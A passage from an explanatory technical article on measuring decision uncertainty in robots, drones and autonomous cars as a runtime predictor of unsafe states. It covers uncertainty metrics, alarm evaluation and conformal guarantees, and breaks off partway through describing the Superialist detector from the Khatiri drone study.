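# Runtime decision uncertainty as a predictor of unsafe behaviour in autonomous systems

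## What decision uncertainty is and how it is measured while a robot runs

Decision uncertainty is how unsure an autonomous system is about its next action. Robots, drones and self-driving cars choose actions many times a second, and engineers would like to know which choices are uncertain before anything goes wrong. This uncertainty can be visible in how a system moves. In one simulation, a drone flying a planned route meets two box-shaped obstacles with a gap between them. In one version of the scene, it flies past smoothly. In another, where one box is in a slightly different place, the drone's nose swings from side to side and its path wavers before it flies into the gap and hits an obstacle.

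Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, simulated about 5,000 flights of a drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), to test this hypothesis: "Uncertain decisions by the UAV likely lead to unsafe states." An unsafe state is one that breaks a stated safety requirement. This drone was required to avoid hitting obstacles and to keep a safe distance from them. If the hypothesis is right, an onboard computer can measure the drone's uncertainty as a proxy for danger before a collision happens.

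The word "likely" allows for exceptions, and some occurred in the same simulations. Some flights wavered but kept a safe distance from obstacles, while others held a steady course much too close to one. A failure with no sign of uncertainty before it is a confident failure, and a monitor that relies on uncertainty alone will miss it. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires measuring both how often uncertainty is followed by danger and how often danger is preceded by uncertainty, since the two rates can differ greatly.

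### What a runtime monitor does

A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches a system while it operates and can raise an alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) defines one kind, the failure detector, as a function that takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns either "ok" or "failure" at each moment. Most failure detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold.

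The alarm is useful only if the system responds to it. One common arrangement is the Simplex architecture. A neural network controls the machine in normal operation, a much simpler backup controller can halt or steady it, and the monitor switches between them. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built this for a balancing pendulum and a small wheeled rover. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same handover for machines built on large pretrained models, and stresses that the backup must be safe and verified as such, but need not match the main controller's abilities.

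The rover's monitor checked physical quantities, such as speed and distance from obstacles, against set limits. Crossing a limit is a good reason to stop, but a rover that is already too close to a wall may have little room left to do so. Nesti and colleagues mention uncertainty estimation as another possible trigger and leave it to future work. It could give an earlier warning, since uncertainty may rise while the obstacle is still some way off.

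A monitor can also ask a person for help. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) describes a self-driving car that disengages and asks a human to take over when its monitor classifies conditions as unsafe. Waymo's driverless taxis already make a milder request, sending questions to "fleet response" agents employed by the company (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation first. During a power cut in December 2025 they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the requests formed a backlog, which in some cases delayed the cars and added to congestion. Because the agents'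 attention is limited, unnecessary requests can delay answers to necessary ones.

### Signals from inside the model

A neural network that steers a car takes in a camera image and returns an angle. It will return an angle for a dirt track even if all its training images came from motorways, and the angle alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, use this example to explain why a single output is not enough. A network that returns a probability for each possible angle has a similar weakness, because in a single pass it can assign a high probability to one angle even when the image is far from the training data.

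Engineers can estimate a network's uncertainty by getting several answers for the same image and measuring how much they differ. Monte Carlo dropout does this with one network. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it after training. For Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the same image through the network T times to get T slightly different angles. A deep ensemble uses several networks of the same design, each trained from different random starting weights.

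With either method, if yₜ is the angle from pass t, the mean and the variance are:

ȳ = (1/T) Σ yₜ

variance = (1/T) Σ yₜ² − ȳ²

Michelmore and colleagues add a constant to the variance to represent noise in the data. Suppose five passes on one image give steering angles of 2, 3, 2, 4 and 4 degrees, with positive angles to the right. The mean is 3 and the variance is 9.8 − 9 = 0.8. Five passes on another image give −10, 12, 8, −6 and 11 degrees. The mean is again 3, but the variance is 93 − 9 = 84. If the second image shows an obstacle straight ahead, two of the angles point left of it, three point right, and the mean points roughly at it.

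Some networks choose among options instead of producing one number. Michelmore and colleagues cut the steering range into 200 intervals of a quarter of a degree and had the network give each a probability. For such a network the natural measure of doubt is predictive entropy. Let p̄(c) be the probability of option c, averaged over all the passes. Then:

H = −Σ p̄(c) log₂ p̄(c)

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when every option is equally likely. What it leaves open is why the probability is spread out. Mutual information separates the reasons by subtracting the average entropy of the individual passes, where Hₜ is the entropy of pass t by itself:

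I = H − (1/T) Σ Hₜ

Suppose the only options for the five scattered angles are "left" and "right". Each of the three right-hand passes gives "right" a probability of 0.95, and each of the two left-hand passes gives it 0.05. The average probability of "right" is 0.59, so the predictive entropy H is 0.98 bits, close to the maximum of 1. Each pass has an entropy of 0.29 bits, and the mutual information is the difference, 0.69 bits. If all five passes instead gave "right" a probability of 0.59, the predictive entropy would still be 0.98 bits, but each pass would also have an entropy of 0.98 bits, so the mutual information would be zero.

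In the first case the passes give conflicting answers, which suggests that the training data did not determine the right choice. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and which more data could reduce. In the second case every pass gives the options nearly equal probability. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the situation itself, so more data would not remove it. Two equally good ways round a tree produce it. *The SLAM Confidence Trap* (2026), a paper on robot mapping, gives the example of thermal noise in a motion sensor. The distinction affects what a robot should do next, and *TRIAGE* (2026) proposes a different intervention for each kind. Neither kind is the same as danger, because a robot can be uncertain about which of two safe routes to take.

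Many newer robots need a less direct calculation. A vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements, often works by flow matching, which turns random noise into a sequence of movements through a series of small adjustments. Calculating the probability of a given movement in such a model takes a lot of computation. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) instead follow one model from noise to movement and measure, at each step, the squared difference between its adjustment and the one a second, separately trained model would make. They then add up these differences, giving later steps more weight. They prove that, for ideal flows, a weighted sum of this kind equals a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Its average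 over pairs of models gives an approximate upper limit on the epistemic uncertainty.

These methods take computing time that a moving robot may not have. Michelmore and colleagues ran 128 passes for every camera frame and processed about six frames a second on a desktop computer. An ensemble needs fewer passes, but developers must train every member and the robot must run them all.

### Disagreement among sampled actions

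Some models generate a movement from random noise, so different noise gives a different movement. A monitor can therefore run a single model several times on the same camera image and compare the movements, without reading anything inside the network. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, call the variation among these movements execution variability. They generate N movements (four in their experiments), take the standard deviation of each component, such as the position of the hand or the opening of the gripper, and average over the components.

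Standard deviation and variance can mislead as measures of decision uncertainty. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and three of five sampled actions steer 10 degrees right while two steer 10 degrees left, the variance is 96. Five samples of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 degrees have a variance of only 8, although they show no clear plan and one of them heads straight for the obstacle. Entropy correctly ranks the second set as more uncertain, at 2.32 bits against 0.97 for the first if every distinct angle has its own bin. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, argue for entropy on these grounds, and their action-chunk entropy sums entropy over all the steps of a planned movement.

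Another method compares plans made at different times. A robot of this type typically plans a stretch of movement, carries out the first part and then plans again, so successive plans overlap. Agia measures how much the distributions of plans differ over the overlap. A large difference suggests that the robot is switching between incompatible courses of action. Römer, Kobras and colleagues object that the score also tends to rise when a robot settles on one of several good options, which is not a fault.

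Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty these samples reflect. Valle and colleagues treat execution variability as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, regard the spread of a single model's predictions as largely aleatoric. Their argument is stronger, because all the samples come from one set of weights and so cannot show what another set, equally consistent with the training data, would have done. The spread may still happen to track gaps in training. In Keller and colleagues' simulated household tasks, a robot's sampled movements spread more widely on the seven tasks for which it had no demonstrations, but most of that link disappeared once it had some demonstrations of every task.

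### Inconsistent commands

Uncertainty can also be measured from a third source, the commands the system issues. This requires only a log, without access to the model or repeated calculation. It also works for machines that aren't controlled by a neural network, where dropout can't be used. And it covers uncertainty that arises anywhere in the system, whereas uncertainty measured inside the camera-processing network may not affect the commands, because the planning software downstream often ignores it.

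Valle and colleagues measure inconsistency with successive differences. If aₜ is the command at step t, then:

change in command = aₜ − aₜ₋₁

change in the rate of change = aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂

They take absolute values and average over the components of the command. If one drone receives heading commands of 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees and another receives 0, 10, 0 and 10, the first formula gives 10 for both, because every command differs from the previous one by 10 degrees. The second formula gives 0 for the drone that is turning steadily and 20 for the one that is going back and forth. Valle and colleagues also use a third difference, which picks up smaller and quicker corrections. Khatiri and colleagues measure uncertainty less explicitly, by training a detector on ordinary heading commands so that it flags unusual patterns.

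Signals of this family miss failures in which the robot's commands stay consistent, such as when an arm has stalled or drifts steadily in the wrong direction. Agia treats such failures as a separate class and uses a different detector that checks whether the task is making progress. These signals can also raise false alarms, for example when a drone with one forward-facing camera turns to look around.

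### Novelty of the input

Much of the research on monitoring measures how far the current input departs from the training data, rather than decision uncertainty. An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution. One method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. After training on ordinary road scenes, it reconstructs a sunny road well and a snowy night badly, and the size of the error serves as a novelty score. Random network distillation, which Römer, Kobras and colleagues use, trains one network to copy the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is accurate on familiar inputs but poor on unfamiliar ones.

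Novelty is an alternative to decision uncertainty as a warning signal, but it does not directly measure uncertainty about the decision. A car may drive well on an unfamiliar snowy road, and a drone may waver in front of two plain, familiar boxes. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues state that a shift in the input alone does not reliably predict failure in modern general-purpose robot models.

Novelty and decision uncertainty are easy to confuse because papers use the same terms for both. Keller and colleagues describe their score as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but they compute it from the distance between the current observation and the training demonstrations inside the model's internal representation. The formula doesn't include actions, so on the definitions used here it measures novelty. They acknowledge that "Unfamiliarity is not harm." In their experiments, mild image noise raised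 the score for the robot's wrist camera without any observed loss of success. Other disturbances, which one of their scores detected almost perfectly, had effects ranging from a drop of less than 20 percentage points in the success rate to complete failure. The approach is popular partly because it takes little computation. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes of processor time with their fastest version, compared with 38.8 minutes for measuring disagreement between two models.

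### Judging a warning signal

Judging whether an alarm was right requires defining the event it is meant to predict. Much of the research on robot arms uses task failure, which means not completing the assigned task. Task failure is not always unsafe, since a gripper can miss an object without hurting anyone. A run can also be unsafe even though the robot completes its task. Valle and colleagues reviewed 908 simulated runs that an automatic check had passed as successes, and found that the robot had collided with objects in some of them. The check looked only at the final state. A signal that predicts task failure well may therefore predict danger poorly, and vice versa.

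An invented example shows how the usual measures work. A delivery robot with an onboard monitor makes 100 runs, and 10 reach an unsafe state.

| | Unsafe state | No unsafe state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| No alarm | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all runs in which the unsafe event occurs, here 10%. Recall is the share of unsafe events with an alarm beforehand, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The two that the monitor missed are confident failures, at least by this signal. Precision is the share of alarms followed by an unsafe event, here 8 of 26, or 31%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe runs with an alarm, here 18 of 90, or 20%. Precision and recall correspond to the two questions in the drone hypothesis. Khatiri and colleagues calculate precision as the probability of an unsafe flight given uncertainty, and recall as the probability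 of uncertainty given an unsafe flight.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. On a quieter route, where only one run in 100 becomes unsafe, the same monitor with the same 80% recall and 20% false-alarm rate would produce an average of 0.8 correct alarms and 19.8 false ones per 100 runs. Its precision would fall to about 4%. Researchers often design their test scenes to provoke failures, which makes the base rate far higher than in ordinary operation, so the precision measured in those tests does not apply to ordinary operation.

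Recall and the false-alarm rate both depend on the threshold. A stricter setting might catch 5 of the 10 unsafe runs with 9 false alarms, while a looser one might catch 9 with 45 false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate over all thresholds. The area under the curve (AUC or AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe run scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Joining the three settings here with straight lines gives an area of 0.82. The area does not change with the base rate, so a monitor with a good AUC can still produce too many false alarms for its operators to handle when unsafe runs are rare.

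Lead time is the time between the first alarm and the event it warns of. If the eight correct alarms came 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 seconds ahead and the robot needs 1.5 seconds to stop, one alarm came too late, and recall is 70% when only the alarms that came in time are counted. Long lead times can also be misleading. Agia's scoring rule, for example, counts an alarm at any point in a failed run as a correct detection. Under such a rule, a monitor that sounds at the start of every run has perfect recall and the longest possible lead time, and only its 100% false-alarm rate shows that its alarms don't predict failure.

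## What theory says about the link between uncertainty and danger

The hypothesis that uncertain decisions "likely lead to unsafe states" can mean three things. The weakest version is that flights with uncertain decisions end in unsafe states more often than other flights. A stronger version is that knowing how uncertain the drone is helps predict danger even when the width of the gap and the drone's speed are already known. The strongest is that uncertainty causes danger, so a more decisive drone would crash less.

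Each version needs its own test. To test co-occurrence, researchers compare how often uncertain and certain flights are unsafe, and equal rates would refute it. To test added information, they compare flights in similar conditions, or check whether adding uncertainty to a prediction based on gap and speed improves it on new flights. If the prediction doesn't improve, the claim fails. To test causation, they change how uncertain the drone is while keeping the scene the same, and see whether the number of collisions changes. The precision and recall that Khatiri and colleagues measured for their drone are evidence of co-occurrence only.

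### A common cause

Uncertainty and danger can occur together because a third factor causes both. Suppose a drone makes 10,000 flights, 20% of them through narrow gaps between obstacles and the rest through wide ones. In narrow gaps, 80% of flights are uncertain and 60% are unsafe. In wide gaps, 5% are uncertain and 1% are unsafe. Suppose also that, within each kind of gap, whether a flight is uncertain is independent of whether it is unsafe.

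| Gap | Decisions | Flights | Unsafe flights | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Uncertain | 1,600 | 960 | 60% |
| Narrow | Certain | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Wide | Uncertain | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Wide | Certain | 7,600 | 76 | 1% |

Of the 2,000 uncertain flights, 964 (48%) are unsafe, compared with 316 (4%) of the 8,000 certain flights. An uncertain flight is therefore about twelve times as likely to be unsafe. But once the width of the gap is known, uncertainty doesn't help predict whether a flight is unsafe, because for each kind of gap, the share of unsafe flights is the same among certain and uncertain flights.

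An alarm based on uncertainty would precede 75% of the unsafe flights, with a precision of 48%. That may be worth having if the drone can't measure the gap. If it can, the uncertainty signal would be redundant, because an alarm for every narrow gap would precede 94% of the unsafe flights, with a precision of 60%. In either case, training the drone never to waver would be a mistake, because it would remove the warning without preventing any of the 1,280 unsafe flights.

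### When uncertainty does cause danger

In some controllers, uncertainty leads directly to a bad action. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker et al., 2019) describes a car whose controller gives equal probability to steering left or right around an obstacle. If its designers penalise the square of the steering error, the best single answer is the mean of the possible angles, which takes the car straight into the obstacle. The danger comes from the averaging rule as much as from the uncertainty. A controller that picked the most likely angle would be just as uncertain but would go round the obstacle, so changing only the rule in an experiment could show how much of the danger it causes.

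Michelmore and colleagues define confidence and safety as separate quantities. Decision confidence is the probability that a network drawn from the trained distribution would choose an action within a set distance of the one the car takes. Suppose the five steering angles in the earlier example, −10, 12, 8, −6 and 11 degrees, each came from one such network, and the tolerance is 4 degrees. If the car steers at the mean, 3 degrees, none of the five angles is within the tolerance, so confidence is zero. If it steers at 11 degrees, three of them are, so confidence is 60%. Probabilistic safety is the probability that the car stays within a set of safe states for a given time. This definition doesn't mention confidence, so any relation between the two has to be established by experiment.

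Uncertainty can also reduce danger. A car that slows down when its uncertainty is high may have fewer collisions in difficult scenes than one whose uncertainty stays low. The first car's records could then show little relation between uncertainty and collisions, even if uncertainty was a good sign of difficulty.

### Confident errors

The link fails most seriously when a model is wrong and its uncertainty is low, because no threshold on the uncertainty score will catch the error without also raising an alarm on many ordinary runs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network is prone to this. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes on its input if the input is positive and returns zero otherwise. A classifier built from such units computes a score for each option,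 and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The proof follows what happens when an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number α:

1. The network divides the space of all inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every score is a linear function of the input.
2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't come back to it. Since there are finitely many, the input αx eventually enters a region and stays there for all larger α.
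3. In that last region, the score of option k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. Unless two options tie, one score grows faster than all the others, and its lead increases in proportion to α.
4. Softmax gives the leading option a probability of 1/(1 + Σ e^(−lead)), with one term in the sum for each other option. As the leads grow, every term shrinks towards zero and the probability approaches 1.

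For example, with two options and a lead of 0.3α, the network's confidence is 57% at α = 1, 95% at α = 10 and 99.99% at α = 30. Its confidence rises because it extends a straight line to distant inputs it has learned nothing about.

The theorem requires that no two options have identical vₖ in the last region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak. More importantly, it requires that α be free to grow. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to camera images. To test whether networks are still overconfident within that limit, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. Normally trained networks gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of these images for each of four datasets. Training the networks to be unsure about noise cut that figure to between 0% and 50%, but a large enough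 α still produced near-certainty when the pixels were unrestricted.

Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout don't remove the problem. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved that, for a set of ReLU classifiers, predictive entropy, mutual information and the variance among the networks all settle at fixed values as one input feature grows without limit. The proof assumes that every class score depends on every feature in the last linear region that each network reaches. Mutual information settles at zero if five networks all become certain of "right", but at 0.97 bits if three become certain of "right" and two of "left". In both cases, it stops responding to how strange the input is. The proof also relies on softmax, so it doesn't carry over to a network that returns a steering angle as a plain number.

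Adding an extra class to the classifier is a partial remedy. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes, because the extra class dominates far from the training data.

Inputs don't have to be extreme to produce confident errors. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 image classifiers on kinds of image absent from their training data. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images as familiar also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones. They argue that this happens because a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels to assign. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane confidently if the aeroplane has a feature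 that separates the two animals. A familiar photograph can also score as highly uncertain because it contains several objects and so has several correct labels.

Li and colleagues also point out that more training data reduces epistemic uncertainty even for kinds of input the data never included. In a demonstration with planes, dogs and trucks, more training data made the uncertainty estimate worse at picking out unfamiliar images. Detection improved only slowly as models got larger. The 60% figure does show that low uncertainty is weak evidence that an input is familiar to the model. It is not an estimate of how many accidents a robot's monitor would miss, because the experiments used still photographs and an unfamiliar image is not necessarily a dangerous one.

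### Uncertainty without danger

High uncertainty can also be a false alarm, for example when several actions are equally good. In one simulated task that Römer, Kobras and colleagues used, a robot arm stacks three blocks, and any of the six possible arrangements is acceptable. Entropy handles a choice between two clear options better than variance does, but it does not measure whether the options are good. If a robot were equally likely to start on any of six arrangements, and each needed a different first movement, the entropy would be 2.58 bits, although none of the movements would be a mistake. That is higher than the 2.32 bits for five steering angles scattered around an obstacle.

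A mistake may be harmless, so the probability that a decision leads to an unsafe state is the probability of an error multiplied by the probability that the error leads to an unsafe state. Uncertainty can at best indicate the probability of an error. A drone over an open field might have a 30% chance of choosing the wrong heading but nothing to hit. Beside a wall, it might have a 2% chance of choosing wrongly, and half of those errors might end in a collision. The probability of a collision is then zero in the field and 1% at the wall, so ranking the two situations by uncertainty would wrongly put the field as more dangerous. A monitor can correct for this by combining uncertainty with distance and speed, but those measurements may then account for most of the monitor's accuracy, so a separate test is needed of whether uncertainty adds information to them.

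### Warnings that come too late

Uncertainty may also rise before every collision, but too late to prevent it. The drone in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) takes about half a second to stop. Its monitor receives 20 depth images a second, so an alarm has to come at least 10 images before the impact.

In one test setting, some obstacles stood directly behind others, hidden from the starting point where the drone chose its path. The controller may have no reason to be uncertain about that path until a hidden obstacle comes into view. If its uncertainty rises only 0.3 seconds before the collision, the flight supports the hypothesis that uncertainty predicts unsafe behaviour, but the drone still crashes.

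### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Since theory doesn't establish that uncertainty precedes danger, some researchers look for guarantees on the alarm itself. Conformal prediction uses past runs to set an alarm threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate on similar runs below a chosen level. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the underlying argument, which depends only on ranking. Suppose engineers have records of 99 successful runs and want false alarms in at most 5% of future successful runs.

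1. For each of the 99 runs, they note the highest uncertainty score at any moment, since one crossing of the threshold is enough to set off the alarm.
2. They sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
3. A new successful run adds a 100th score. If the new run is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order.
4. They set the threshold at the 95th smallest of the original scores. The new score exceeds it only by taking one of the places from 96 to 100, which has a probability of 5%.

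If the 95th smallest score is 1.8 bits, the alarm sounds whenever uncertainty rises above 1.8 bits. In general, for N runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate ε, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. When ε is 5% and there are fewer than 19 runs, k exceeds N, so no recorded score is high enough to serve as the threshold.

The argument holds only if the old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning every order of the 100 runs was equally likely. This condition can fail if the lighting changes, the robot moves to another building or its developers retrain the controller. The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have collected. The true rate varies between sets according to a Beta distribution, here with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, so a particular monitor could easily have a false-alarm rate of 3%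 or 7%.

The four steps don't require the score to be related to danger. If the engineers replaced the uncertainty score with one random number per run, the false-alarm rate would still be 5%, and the alarm would sound in only 5% of failed runs. A score that tends to be lower in failed runs, for example because an arm stalls and its commands become steady, could miss all of them and still meet the same guarantee.

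Engineers calibrate some monitors only on successful runs. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, do this because failures are expensive to collect and hard to list in advance. When their robot tried to put a square on a peg, for example, the square might slip out of the gripper early or late, end up tilted on the peg, or never leave the table. Their guarantee covers only false alarms. Römer, Kobras and colleagues, who also calibrate on successful runs, state that their bound concerns recognising successes, "not failures". Both groups therefore have to measure in experiments what share of failures their monitors catch.

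### Guarantees on missed failures

With records of unsafe runs, engineers can apply the ranking argument in the other direction. Given 99 unsafe runs, they set the threshold at the fifth smallest score. A new unsafe run of the same kind then has at most about a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold and being missed by the monitor. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) developed this approach for robots and driver warnings, and found that about 30 unsafe examples are enough in practice for a 5% miss rate.

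The guarantee again holds for any score, but here a poor score causes false alarms. If the score were a random number, the alarm would have to go off in about 95% of safe runs to catch 95% of unsafe ones. Having too few unsafe examples also causes false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that a system of their type with T unsafe examples and a miss rate of at most ε must have a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (1 + T)ε. With nine examples and a 2% miss rate, this minimum is 80%. On real driving data, their false-alarm rate was below 1% in many settings, but their score was the predicted distance to other vehicles, adjusted for the car's speed and direction. The result shows that the method can work with a good score, but it doesn't show whether decision uncertainty is a good score.

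They also point out that misses may come in clusters. A driver who has at most one serious emergency can treat the 5% as the chance that the monitor will miss it. A company with thousands of cars can't assume that its misses will be spread out, because a condition that makes the monitor fail in one car may make it fail in many at once. In their two driving datasets, however, the misses were not highly correlated.

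Whoever labels the runs decides what counts as "unsafe". Feldman and colleagues asked a person to watch flights and stop each one when it first looked unsafe, then calibrated a warning on the states at which the person intervened. The resulting bound covers what that person would consider unsafe, and it doesn't by itself provide any lead time. To get lead time, the person can stop flights earlier, or the engineers can label a state from several moments before the failure.

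Farid and colleagues use a different kind of guarantee, from a branch of learning theory called PAC-Bayes. They run the robot's controller in many simulated environments, label each run as a success or a failure, and train a second network to predict the label from the camera images. In their bound, N is the number of environments, δ is the probability that the guarantee doesn't hold, and KL measures how far training moved the predictor from a starting point fixed in advance:

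true error ≤ training error + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

If KL is 50 and δ is 1%, the added term is 5.5 percentage points with 10,000 environments and 54 points with 100. Guarantees of this kind need far more data than conformal prediction. Luo and colleagues calculate that the number of unsafe examples required grows with 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for their conformal method. For a 5% miss rate and a δ of 5%, the standard bound they use requires about 600 unsafe examples. In return, the guarantee holds for the particular predictor the engineers have trained, except with probability δ. A conformal guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, and Farid and colleagues show in a small example that many individual predictors exceed the guaranteed error rate.

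A failure predictor can meet a low bound on total error and still miss most or all failures. Farid and colleagues construct a case in which 12.5% of runs fail and the available observations never make failure more likely than success. The predictor with the lowest total error always forecasts success, so it is wrong in only 12.5% of runs but misses every failure. They therefore derive a second bound that can limit missed failures and false alarms separately.

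In their main drone test, the controller crashed in 25% of simulated flights. The theoretical upper bound on the predictor's total error was 12.8%, and its measured error was 10.1%. They then flew a real drone 30 times, half of them in the setting with hidden obstacles. The predictor caught all 11 flights that would have ended in a crash and raised three false alarms, but so small a sample is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 24%. The predictor learned directly from images and labels, without any measure of the controller's uncertainty, so its success is evidence that failures are predictable, but not that uncertainty predicts them.

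The guarantee assumes that training and future environments are all drawn independently from the same distribution. It also becomes hard to use when failures are rare. The best controller in these experiments succeeded in about 87.5% of runs, and Farid and colleagues acknowledge that a success rate of 99.9% might require a very large number of training runs. At that rate, collecting even the 30 unsafe examples that suffice for a conformal threshold would take about 30,000 runs. Failures are easier to collect in simulation, but the guarantee then applies to real runs only to the extent that they resemble the simulated ones. When Farid and colleagues moved a predictor for mug-grasping from simulation to a real arm, it was wrong in 4 of 30 trials (13.3%) in one setting, slightly above the theoretical limit of 13.0%. They suggest that the excess could come from the small number of trials and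 from differences between simulated and real camera images.

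## The drone study that tested the hypothesis directly

In theory, uncertainty can precede danger, but researchers have to measure how often it does. Khatiri and colleagues did this for one type of drone. Three of them labelled 731 simulated flights as safe or unsafe and as certain or uncertain, and the team then measured how often the labels coincided. They also built a detector called Superialist to test whether a computer could recognise uncertain flights while they were still in progress.

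### The drone and its obstacle courses

The simulated drone ran PX4, an open-source autopilot that flies a planned route from point to point. The autopilot ignores obstacles when it calculates the next point. A second program, PX4-Avoidance, compares that point with the view from the drone's single forward-facing stereo camera and substitutes a safer point if an obstacle is in the way. Each new point comes with a heading, the direction the nose should face. The study looked for uncertainty in these commands.

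PX4-Avoidance plans the drone's route without a neural network. According to PX4, the planner works from a histogram of the obstacles around the drone and keeps little record of what it has explored. This saves computing power, but the planner doesn't find the best path. A drone that must turn away from one route to look at another could therefore switch back and forth between the two for some time.

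To find difficult courses, Khatiri and colleagues used Surrealist, a program they had built earlier. It places two boxes near the route, simulates flights, changes one box slightly and repeats, looking for layouts that lower a score. In the original version, the score was the smallest combined distance from any point on the drone's path to the two boxes. Lowering this score favoured layouts in which the drone flew between the boxes, and the search then narrowed the gap. This version produced 542 of the labelled flights, over 53 courses.

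For the new study, the team let the search resize and rotate the box as well as move it. They also changed the score to favour courses on which the drone behaved unpredictably. The simulator flew each course nine times, since random variation in the sensors and software can send the drone along a different path each time. The new score was:

score = smallest combined distance − average deviation of the nine paths from their mean path

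The second term counted only when it exceeded a set minimum. A low score therefore meant that the drone came close to both boxes and that its path varied from run to run. Khatiri and colleagues assumed that varying paths reflected greater uncertainty. Searches from six starting layouts produced about 5,000 flights in six datasets. The team kept 767 flights from the most varied dataset for training the detector and labelled the dataset's other 189, which covered 21 courses.

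### Labelling the flights

The three raters independently looked at plots of the drone's path that showed the obstacles and the drone's smallest distance from them. The majority decided each label.

The raters called a flight unsafe if the drone came within 1 metre of an obstacle, or if it came within 1 to 3 metres on a path that suggested a high risk of collision. They called a flight uncertain if the drone moved erratically or inconsistently during part of it. Occasional changes of direction didn't count if the drone was just discovering its surroundings. The raters disagreed about 10.5% of the 189 flights and 6.5% of the 542, mostly in borderline cases.

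| Label | 189 flights | 542 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and uncertain | 16 | 123 |
| Unsafe and certain | 9 | 15 |
| Safe and uncertain | 16 | 43 |
| Safe and certain | 148 | 361 |

Khatiri and colleagues used these counts to calculate the two rates the hypothesis is about, with 95% confidence intervals to show how far off each could be given the limited number of flights.

| Rate | 189 flights | 542 flights |
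|---|---|---|
| Uncertain flights that were unsafe | 50% (33.6–66.4%) | 74.1% (66.9–80.2%) |
| Unsafe flights that were uncertain | 64% (44.5–79.8%) | 89.1% (82.8–93.3%) |

According to the published summary, "up to 89%" of unsafe states show significant uncertainty and "up to 74%" of uncertain decisions lead to unsafe states. Both figures come from the 542 flights. On the more varied courses, half of the uncertain flights ended safely and more than a third of the unsafe flights showed no significant uncertainty.

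In two published examples of confident failure, the drone adjusted its direction several times but chose its final, unsafe route without wavering.

Khatiri and colleagues report enough counts to compare the risk in uncertain and certain flights, though they don't make the comparison themselves. Among the 189 flights, 16 of 32 uncertain flights were unsafe (50%), compared with 9 of 157 certain ones (5.7%), so uncertain flights were 8.7 times as likely to be unsafe. Among the 542 flights, 74.1% of uncertain flights and 4.0% of certain ones were unsafe, a ratio of 18.6. The weakest version of the hypothesis, that uncertain flights are unsafe more often than other flights, clearly holds in these simulations.

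### How Superialist detects uncertainty

Superialist uses only the heading commands issued so far. In preliminary tests, heading was the most reliable sign of uncertainty, and adding the drone's position made the detector fit its training data too closely. The detector works in four steps:

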